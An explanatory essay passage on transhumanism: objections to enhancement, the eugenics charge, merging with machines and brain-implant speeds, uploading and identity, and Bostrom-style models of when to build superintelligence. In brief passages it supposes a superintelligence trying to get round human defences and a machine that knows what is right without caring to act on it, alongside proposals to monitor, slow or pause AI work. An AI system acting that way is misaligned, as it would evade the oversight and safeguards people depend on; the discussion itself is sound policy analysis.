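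Bostrom answers that posthumans could have dignity too, without taking any away from humans. Societies have already extended equal rights to groups they once excluded, and they don't give more intelligent people extra votes. More says that transhumanists typically judge a being's moral standing by its own qualities rather than its species, so creatures with similar levels of sapience and sentience get similar status. This standard would protect a talking machine or an uploaded mind, but it doesn't settle Fukuyama's question, because beings with much higher levels might still get higher status.

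The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that enhanced beings would not have a higher moral status than humans, because moral status works like a threshold. Anyone who can reason and be held responsible has full rights, and greater ability adds no more. Nicholas Agar isn't convinced that beings with a higher status are impossible, and thinks people should avoid creating them. Buchanan's view fits how the law treats people now, but it would do little to protect humans if posthumans rejected it. People have often denied rights to others whose minds were just as good as their own.

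Each objection covers some enhancements better than others.

| Objection | An adult takes a mild memory drug | Parents slightly raise a child's intelligence | An adult becomes posthuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandel: giftedness | Weakly | Strongly | Strongly |
| Kass: repugnance | Rarely | For some people | For many people |
| Habermas: design by others | No | Yes | No |
| Unequal access | If it is expensive | If it is expensive | Yes, with much higher stakes |
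| Fukuyama: equal dignity | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Agar: loss of human goods | No | No | Yes |

Only Sandel's objection is to enhancement itself, whatever its size or price. Someone could accept both the reversal test and Agar's conclusion, because the test is strongest for small changes and Agar objects only to large ones.

### The charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that transhumanism belongs to a family of ideologies with roots in the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that this family of ideologies motivates the race to build artificial general intelligence.

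Gebru and Torres point out that Huxley was a lifelong eugenicist, who became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after his essay. Transhumanists, they say, then revived the aim of improving humanity, with genetic technology and parental choice in place of controlled breeding. They also find eugenicists' prejudices among modern transhumanists, including a fixation on IQ. One of their examples is a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023. They argue that the same attitudes now shape AI, where companies pursue a vaguely defined system that nobody can properly test, while marginalised people are harmed. They would rather developers built systems for specific, well-defined tasks.

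The history is partly right. Huxley wrote in the essay that the aim must be "quality of people, not mere quantity". He was arguing for limits on population growth, but given his other commitments he probably meant more than that. His connection to the modern movement is less direct. If More's account is correct, the Extropians took neither the word nor the doctrine from Huxley. More does, however, count Haldane, who also took part in the eugenics debates of his time, among the movement's forerunners.

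A view's descent from eugenics doesn't show that it is wrong, and modern statistics also owes a great deal to eugenicists. Transhumanists point out that the worst crimes of eugenics were coercive. Governments sterilised people against their will, which morphological freedom would forbid. The *FAQ* rejects both the coercion and the racial and class prejudice behind it. James Hughes, a former head of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that the acronym lumps together movements that disagree with one another and ignores left-wing transhumanists. More reports that libertarians dominated the early movement but that liberal democrats later became just as prominent. Some of the seven groups have also argued for slowing AI down, which counts against the claim that one ideology drives the AI race.

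These replies don't address how a population can change through free choices as well as through laws. The Danish state offers every pregnant woman screening for Down's syndrome and forces nobody to act on the result, and almost all who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy. Some disabled people see this as a judgement on lives like theirs. Transhumanists can say that each woman was entitled to decide, and that wanting a child without a condition implies no contempt for people who have it. But how free the choice is depends on what help the family would get if she continued the pregnancy, and a right to decide doesn't provide that help if it obliges nobody to pay for it.

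## Could people keep pace by merging with machines?

People who expect machines to surpass humans have often proposed merging with them. Their proposals range from working closely with a chatbot to replacing the brain with a computer. The versions that already work help people with paralysis a great deal, but they wouldn't let anyone keep pace with a superintelligence.

### The case for joining

Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building a mind from nothing because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wanted human–computer teams to enter chess tournaments and software that people would guide as well as consult. He also considered linking computers directly to the brain. A slow link might not need to reach exactly the right neurons, since people could learn to use whatever connection they got, and he thought even 100 bits a second would greatly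 help stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but engineers would have to understand the fine wiring of vision and place a huge number of electrodes precisely. He thought adding a new channel of that size to an adult brain would be harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could form around the connection.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that the merge had already begun, because phones and search engines were shaping what people did and thought. It could go further through electrodes in the brain, or people could become close friends with a chatbot. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. Otherwise, people might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer,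 then hands over control). His public position has since softened. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them.

Even if some people merge with some AI systems, other systems will still have no human part, and the conflict Altman fears could be with those. Friendship between a person and a chatbot also doesn't give them the same aims.

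In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil describes a much deeper merger, in which microscopic devices would enter the brain through the bloodstream and connect the upper layers of the neocortex, which handle abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Nobody has built such devices. He compares this connection to the growth of the neocortex in human ancestors, which made language and art possible. The skull stopped that growth, but nothing similar limits the cloud, so he expects the artificial part to eventually do most of a person's thinking.

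Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, once gave its mission statement as "If you can't beat em, join em". His reason is that people exchange information with computers too slowly. In a 2017 speech in Dubai, he said that computers can communicate at a trillion bits a second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. If this slow connection is what holds people back, a faster one should help them keep up.

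### What implants can do

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The user tries to move a hand, and software learns which patterns of brain activity match which movements. The implant sends cursor commands to an ordinary computer and gives its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, no extra capacity for thought. Vance's magazine article *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, therefore overstates what the implant does when it presents Arbaugh as someone with AI "fused right into his brain".

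Few people have an implanted brain–computer interface. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when US regulators let it start a pivotal trial (one meant to supply the main evidence for approval) in people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses them. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Before Neuralink, academic groups did most of this work. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of the research, found 15 studies of implants within the cortex, covering 29 cases. None of those patients had functional use of their arms and legs, so they had far more to gain from brain surgery than a healthy person would.

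Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. Choosing one of *N* targets counts as log₂(N − 1) bits, and each wrong choice cancels a right one. On a grid of 1,025 squares, every choice is worth 10 bits, so someone who gets 66 right and 2 wrong in a minute scores 64 × 10 ÷ 60, or 10.7 bits a second.

In 2017 the best participant in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. A Neuralink participant reached 11.32 in 2026, beating the company's previous record of 10.39. Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that these are the company's own results and that laboratories use different tasks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. In the same announcement,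 Neuralink reported that training its software on 50,000 hours of recordings had cut calibration for some participants from ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week, which may matter more to users than the speed record.

Speech implants record the brain signals for moving the lips, tongue and larynx. Software estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, then finds the most likely sentence. The best long-term evidence comes from Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. When he tried to speak aloud in formal tests, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right, at 31 words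 a minute. Mouthing the words silently took less effort and raised his speed to 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent. In everyday use, 53 per cent of his sentences came out exactly right the first time, and he corrected another 13 per cent.

Neuralink reported a faster result in October 2026, 75 words a minute with about one word in 17 wrong. It comes from one participant in the first week of use, and the company hasn't published a peer-reviewed paper, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Three years earlier, a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, with almost one word in four wrong. Accuracy has improved much more than speed, which is still less than half the roughly 160 words a minute of ordinary conversation.

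An implant for typing is slower but very accurate. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, two paralysed participants tried to move their fingers as if typing on a normal keyboard and reached up to 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong.

### Is the link or the brain the limit?

Musk blames people's slow output on their thumbs. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister also estimated it at about 10 bits a second, but they attributed the limit to the brain. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister made similar calculations for video games, memory contests and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and most of the results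 fell between 5 and 50 bits a second. The eyes take in more than a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits a second with an implant, and suggested that a telephone would be enough for that.

The table puts the implants on the same scale, counting five bits per word and ignoring errors.

| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
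| Typing by implant | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Harrell's cursor | | 2.9 |
| Harrell's speech in daily use | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's speech trial, one person | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | | 8–10 |
| Neuralink's best cursor result | | 11.3 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The link between brain and machine still limits speech, since people can talk at least twice as fast as any implant has let them. For moving a cursor, the best implants are now about as fast as the hand. If the hand was the limit, rates should keep climbing well past those of mouse users, but if the brain is the limit, they should level off nearby. The latest record beat the previous one by 9 per cent, which looks more like levelling off, although two records are very little evidence. In 2024 Musk expected implants to beat the world record by orders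 of magnitude within years. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes his promise from October that output will vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing "in a few years".

The electrodes don't seem to be the obstacle. Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, claims more than 200 bits a second in its *Clinical Study*. But the company ran that benchmark in sheep, and it measured how well software could tell which sounds an animal had heard. Sensory areas carry far more information than anyone turns into decisions, so an implant could read 200 bits a second from someone who can't decide what to say that quickly. Paradromics also reports that its first long-term human participant, who received her implant in June 2026, shows distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech. Decoding imagined speech might spare people the effort of trying to move their mouths, but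 they would still have to think of the words.

The figure of 10 bits a second depends on what is counted. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured the information in syllables and put speech at about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that Zheng and Meister leave out the constant unconscious control that keeps a body upright and moving. Both points seem right, but Musk's argument still fails, because even if the true limit were 100 bits a second, his computers would be ten billion times as fast.

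Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that sending more data into the brain would do little for a person's thinking unless the brain also got better at making sense of it. The eye already delivers nearly ten million bits a second to brain areas that specialise in interpreting them. He added that people can get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside the skull, without the risk of infection or bleeding.

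Kurzweil could reply that the 10-bit limit applies to behaviour, and that a cloud extension would take part in thinking before any behaviour occurs. This is the best answer available, but another of Bostrom's doubts applies to it. Computers exchange files easily because they share standard formats, whereas each brain represents ideas in its own way. Neuralink hopes to combine recordings from many users into a general decoder for the motor cortex, which suggests that brains are alike enough for movement. But engineers can check whether a cursor went where the user wanted, and they have no comparable check for a half-formed thought about justice. Bostrom did allow that a brain might gradually learn to use an implant, as a baby's brain learns to interpret signals from its eyes, but nobody has shown this for abstract thought.

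So far, merging with AI mostly means giving it instructions. Neuralink is testing a feature that lets users start an AI agent on a task by thinking "Hey Neuralink". This avoids the bottleneck, because ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 plans. Understanding the plans takes longer. A person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to finish a 100,000-word report, and an AI company could produce thousands of such reports in that time.

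### Chess with a human partner

Chess players have tested whether a person still contributes once the machine is better. Garry Kasparov organised the first major match between human–computer teams in 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month before. Once both men had a program to check their tactics, Kasparov's advantage in calculation disappeared.

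In 2005 two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. They were skilled at probing their programs' suggestions and deciding which program to trust when the suggestions differed. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. As late as 2014, according to Kevin Kelly, teams of people and programs won 53 games in one such event, while programs playing alone won 42.

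Chess programs have improved enormously since 2005, when teams looked like a lasting answer to better machines. Suppose a player disagrees with her program ten times in a game and is right once. If she overrules it every time, she makes the team's play worse nine times. She helps only if she can tell which objection is right, and that gets harder as the program improves. Choosing between programs with different weaknesses, the skill that won then, also matters less once one program has few weaknesses left. Correspondence chess still allows computer help and gives players days for each move, and nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. A good human partner therefore seems to make very little difference to results.

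The pattern extends beyond chess. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Teams tended to do better than their stronger member when that was the human, and worse when it was the AI. Participants in most of these experiments had not worked with AI for long, so training might improve the results, but for people to keep pace, it would have to keep improving them as the machines got better.

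A person can still contribute to a human-machine team by choosing its goals, a role that doesn't exist in chess because the rules set the goal. But someone who chooses the goals and can't follow the work has to rely on the machines' honesty, as a client relies on a contractor's. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts that people will need a much closer fusion with machines to keep understanding the world, and this may be a better reason to merge than competing.

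### Uploading

Uploading is the only form of merging that could remove the brain's speed limit. If a computer ran a faithful copy of someone's brain a hundred times faster, its 10 bits a second would become 1,000, and there could be as many copies as there were computers to run them. Uploads could therefore keep up with a human-like mind running fast, but not with a qualitatively better mind.

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers gave one argument that an upload would be the same person and one that it would not. For the optimistic argument, he imagined surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old neurons did.

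1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, since nobody dies from such a small replacement.
2. If that holds for every month, the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.
3. The Dave of month 100 is an upload, so a person can survive uploading.

The argument assumes that the circuits preserve consciousness. Chalmers defends this assumption by supposing the opposite, that Dave's experience fades as circuits replace his neurons. Because the circuits do everything the neurons did, Dave would still say that colours looked as vivid as ever. He would be a rational person who was completely wrong about his own experience, which Chalmers finds implausible.

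For the pessimistic argument, suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts a digital copy. Dave is still in the chair, so the copy is somebody else. Now suppose the scan kills him. The copy is the same as in the first case, and it seems odd that Dave's death could turn it into Dave. If it can't, destructive uploading is death followed by the creation of someone similar.

It is difficult to accept both conclusions. Surgeons could replace 1 per cent of the brain each minute, or each millisecond, making the gradual method almost the same as the sudden one, and no obvious speed separates survival from death. Chalmers was more confident that people would survive the gradual method, but his first premise is weaker than it looks. A man whose mind gradually turned into Haydn's would also change only slightly each month, yet by the end he would seem to be gone. Chalmers can answer that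 Dave keeps his memories and character throughout, but then Dave's survival depends on his psychology, and the copy in the other room has the same psychology.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that the man had survived. The two patients can't both be him, because they are two people. Yet Parfit argues that this double success can't be as bad as death, because the man's connection to each patient is as good as it would have been if the other half had failed.

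On Parfit's view, someone facing a destructive upload has most of what they should want, whether or not the upload is "really" them. Many people can't believe this. If Dave learned after a harmless scan that he had a week to live, the copy's good health would probably not comfort him much. Parfit accepted that his view was hard to believe, but thought people resisted it because they mistakenly believed that identity is a deep further fact.

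His view also poses a problem for Kurzweil. Psychological connections come in degrees, so a faithful copy preserves almost all of what matters, but a merger that expands a mind a millionfold might preserve very little. Vinge recognized this problem in 1993. He thought an immortal mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop", while one that grew enough might feel no kinship with the person it had once been.

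### How far brain emulation has got

Emulating a brain means mapping its neurons and connections, working out how each one behaves, and running the whole system on a computer. In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in a small worm, *C. elegans*. Decades later, nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

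In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simplified simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contained about half a billion connections, and matched the wiring to recordings of neural activity made while the mouse was alive.

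A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Going from a map of the worm's neurons to a map of the fly's brain took 38 years, which means the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years on average. At that pace, a complete human map would take about another 80 years. Software now does much of the tracing, so progress should be faster. If the size of the largest mapped brain doubled every year, a human map would take about 19 years, and researchers would then have to turn it into a working mind. Under most forecasts, human-level AI would arrive before that, unless AI itself did the neuroscience.

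To map the mouse tissue, researchers also had to cut it into nearly 28,000 slices, and this kind of destructive scanning leaves people worrying about copies. Chalmers's more reassuring procedure needs artificial parts that can take over from living neurons, which existing methods don't provide. The closest attempt so far is probably a memory implant that Robert Hampson and colleagues tested in epilepsy patients in 2018, though it assisted living tissue without replacing any. It stimulated the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, with patterns calculated from each patient's own brain activity, and improved short-term recall by about a third.

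## Should the singularity be hastened?

People who can't keep pace with a superintelligence may still be able to influence when it arrives. Some people want it as soon as possible because it might prevent most of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Others think hurrying could kill everyone. By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing limits on their own industry, while the US government was refusing to slow it down.

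### The case for speed

The Extropian Mark Potts coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* (2000) reserved the term for people who work to bring the singularity about. He had explained why he wanted to do so in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he saw no quicker way to end disease, old age and dictatorship than to build something more intelligent than humans.

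The journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision, and the best-known insult, "the rapture for nerds", comes from the novelist Ken MacLeod. A wish to be saved from death may well explain why some people believe in the singularity too readily, but it doesn't affect the moral argument for hastening it. If superintelligence would end most deaths, bringing it forward by one day would save more lives than most charities ever do.

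Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 and reached the same conclusion from physics. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". He starts from a theory that matter tends to organise itself into forms, such as life, that capture and use more energy. He thinks civilisation continues this process and that people should help it along by building AI quickly and letting markets direct it, even if intelligence eventually leaves human bodies behind. The theory is disputed, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if it were right, because processes that release energy quickly, such as forest fires, can be harmful.

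In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen praised the movement and made a simpler argument. He said that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down causes deaths, which he called "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas included existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) and the precautionary principle. His firm's investments in AI companies don't make the argument wrong, and regulators do tend to notice the people a new drug harms more than the people who die waiting for it.

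The manifesto counts the deaths that delaying AI would cause, but not any that AI might cause. Many of its examples also don't require superintelligence. A company can build software that drives cars or designs drugs without building a system that improves itself, so a government could encourage such software while slowing work on self-improving systems. The case for hurrying superintelligence depends on the deaths that only superintelligence could prevent, which probably means most deaths from ageing.

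### Why Bostrom put safety first

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated a far larger loss from delay by counting people who don't exist yet. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would rise to about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

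Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise total well-being should give safety priority "number one, two, three and four", even though these numbers seem to make speed more important than anything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only about 1 per cent of a billion-year future, while extinction would waste all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years, and no policy could plausibly cause a delay that long.

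The argument depends on the assumptions that a life in the distant future counts as much as one now, and that creating a happy person is good in the same way as helping an existing one. Bostrom also considered people who reject the second assumption and care only about those who exist or will exist anyway. They have a much better reason to hurry, because someone alive today might live enormously long, but only if the technology arrives before they die. They therefore have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction.

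Yudkowsky changed his mind about hastening the singularity at around the same time, for a different reason. By his later account, he had believed that if anything was right or worth doing, a superintelligence would discover it and do it, and that if nothing was, there was nothing to lose. So he thought its builders didn't need to give it good aims. In 2000 he helped found an institute to build AI quickly, but within a year he had begun to doubt that a machine that discovered what was right would do it. It could know exactly what people consider right and have no motive to act on it.

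For years Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted the singularity, provided that somebody first worked out how to give a machine safe aims. By 2023 he had concluded that nobody would do so in time, and in *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares extend the proposed ban to research on better algorithms. But Bostrom notes in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the two still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

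### How much risk is a year worth?

Suppose that only people now alive count, and that a successful superintelligence would immediately end all deaths. Bringing it forward by a year saves 60 million lives. If hurrying also adds to the risk of extinction, the two effects balance when

added risk × 8 billion = 60 million

If hastening the singularity by a year would save 60 million lives, the break-even point is an added extinction risk of 0.75 percentage points, given a world population of 8 billion. Adding half a point would cause 40 million deaths on average, so the haste would be worth it, but adding two points would cause 160 million.

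The break-even point moves a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Added risk at which a year's haste breaks even |
|---|---|
| Only the living count, and success ends all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Only the living count, and success ends the two-thirds of deaths that ageing causes | 0.5 points |
| Only the living count, and success adds ten years to each life without curing ageing | 0.15 points |
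| Future people count, over a billion years or more | under 0.0000001 points |
| Future people count, and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year until superintelligence removes them | about 0.1 points |

The third row gives losses in years of life. People who die during a year's delay lose ten years each, or 600 million years in total. Extinction would take about 50 years from each of 8 billion people, or 400 billion years in total. The loss from the delay is 0.15 per cent of the loss from extinction. The fourth row follows from *Astronomical Waste*.

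The last row gives people who care about the distant future a reason to hurry that the 2003 paper mostly leaves out: an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could end civilisation during a delay. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. In this model, humanity should wait as long as a year of safety work improves the odds of a good launch by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity in that year. For example, if safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival would gamble sooner, so better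 safety techniques might tempt them to launch earlier without making the world much safer.

Whether to hasten the singularity depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a year of safety work would remove, and nobody has measured either. If the risk is 10 per cent and a year's work removes a tenth of it, waiting lowers the risk by one percentage point, and even someone who counts only people alive today should wait. If the risk is 1 per cent, the same work lowers it by only 0.1 points, and that person should hurry.

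### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom's 2026 paper works through the choice for people now alive. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average. A superintelligence that kept everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old would raise this to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, instead of never, gives people a longer life on average if

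(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. That limit depends on success bringing a cure for ageing. If success only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. The 97 per cent limit also depends on people valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. If they value each successive year 3 per cent less, it falls to about 44 per cent.

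Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. They should launch once the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence arrives (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. At that point, waiting longer would lose as much through ordinary deaths as it gained in safety. The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column is calculated from the formula.

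| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace or when the starting risk is extremely high. If safety work is slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that people should accept even a terrible risk at once. If it is very fast, they don't need to wait long.

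Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short delay, because it assumes an annual chance of dying of 1 in 40, which implies 200 million deaths a year. About 60 million people actually die each year, since much of the world's population is young. With the real death rate of 0.75 per cent and safety work that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, not 19. The wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent then grows from eight months to roughly a decade, slightly less than the formula's 11 years because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Bostrom's case for short delays is therefore much weaker than his tables suggest, unless safety research is fast.

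Another of his models separates the years before anyone can build such a system from a pause between building and releasing it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can finally test the real thing and use it to help them. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20 per cent, falling by 5 per cent a year until the system arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, before the decline slows. If people could choose both the pace and the pause, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years.

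That advice assumes that there will be a burst of fast safety work, which is a guess, and that someone will be able to stop at the last moment. A company that has spent years racing to build the system will have investors and rivals pressing it to launch. Bostrom includes safety tests in a later model, so that people launch sooner when tests go well and wait when they fail. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

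The mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Bostrom's paper as accelerationism. In *full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any policy by itself, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. This omission matters more than the figures in his tables, because his own 2003 argument implies that anyone who gives future people even a small fraction of the weight they give the living should accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk, unless the delay brings dangers of its own.

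Bostrom lists many ways that pausing AI development could backfire. A pause might come too early, so that people lose patience before it could help. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends, or the pause might become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading company using some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up.

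### Slowing one thing and speeding up another

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. A conversation with Kurzweil had persuaded him that intelligent machines might come within decades, and he was horrified. He worried most about robots, engineered germs and microscopic machines that could copy themselves, because they could go on doing damage, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that small groups would need only knowledge to make these new weapons, not the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous lines of research, as countries had given up biological weapons by treaty in 1972.

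The treaty is a mixed precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields of research would deprive people of cures, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce this. AI has so far been easier to control than Joy feared, since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. That advantage will shrink if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

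In 2002 Bostrom proposed an alternative, differential technological development, in which governments and researchers delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Suppose an AI that can design new viruses is four years away and a good general defence against viruses is seven years away. The world will be exposed for three years. Slowing all progress to half speed moves the dates to eight and fourteen years, so the exposure lasts six. Doubling the speed of all progress cuts the exposure to a year and a half, which is an argument for general acceleration, though people would also have less time to react to anything unexpected. Bringing the defence forward by three years, or delaying the AI by three, removes the exposure.

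Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a movement on this idea in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, partly in reply to Andreessen. He agreed that most technology has been very good for people and that delaying it does harm, but thought AI was a special case because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means giving priority to technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anybody power over them. His examples include faster vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, software proved secure, and tools that help readers spot false claims.

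Most people could support these projects whatever they think about superintelligence, but defence is hard to separate from attack. An AI that finds security holes helps a company to repair them and a criminal to use them. Defence may also be slower. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. And air filters won't stop a superintelligence that is trying to get round them. Buterin seems to have recognised this, because in January 2025 he also proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week.

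### The dispute of 2026

The evidence that AI was speeding up its own development turned these proposals into practical politics. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues don't ask for an immediate pause. They want policymakers to prepare for an intelligence explosion before they know whether one is coming, and set three priorities:

- **See what is happening.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Auditors might work inside the companies, as nuclear inspectors do at power stations.
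- **Be able to steer and slow it.** Governments would develop options such as a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, ways to check that other countries keep an agreement, and procedures for pausing particular research work in a data centre.
- **Prepare to adapt.** Governments would write emergency plans, build defences against misuse, and make sure that officials with powerful AI can't escape the control of courts and legislatures.

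Better reporting has the strongest case of the three, because it is fairly cheap and would help even if no intelligence explosion came. It would also give forecasters the figures they lack on returns to research and experimental compute. The power to slow companies down is riskier, because a government could use a badly designed rule to hold back every company except a favourite, as the paper itself warns.

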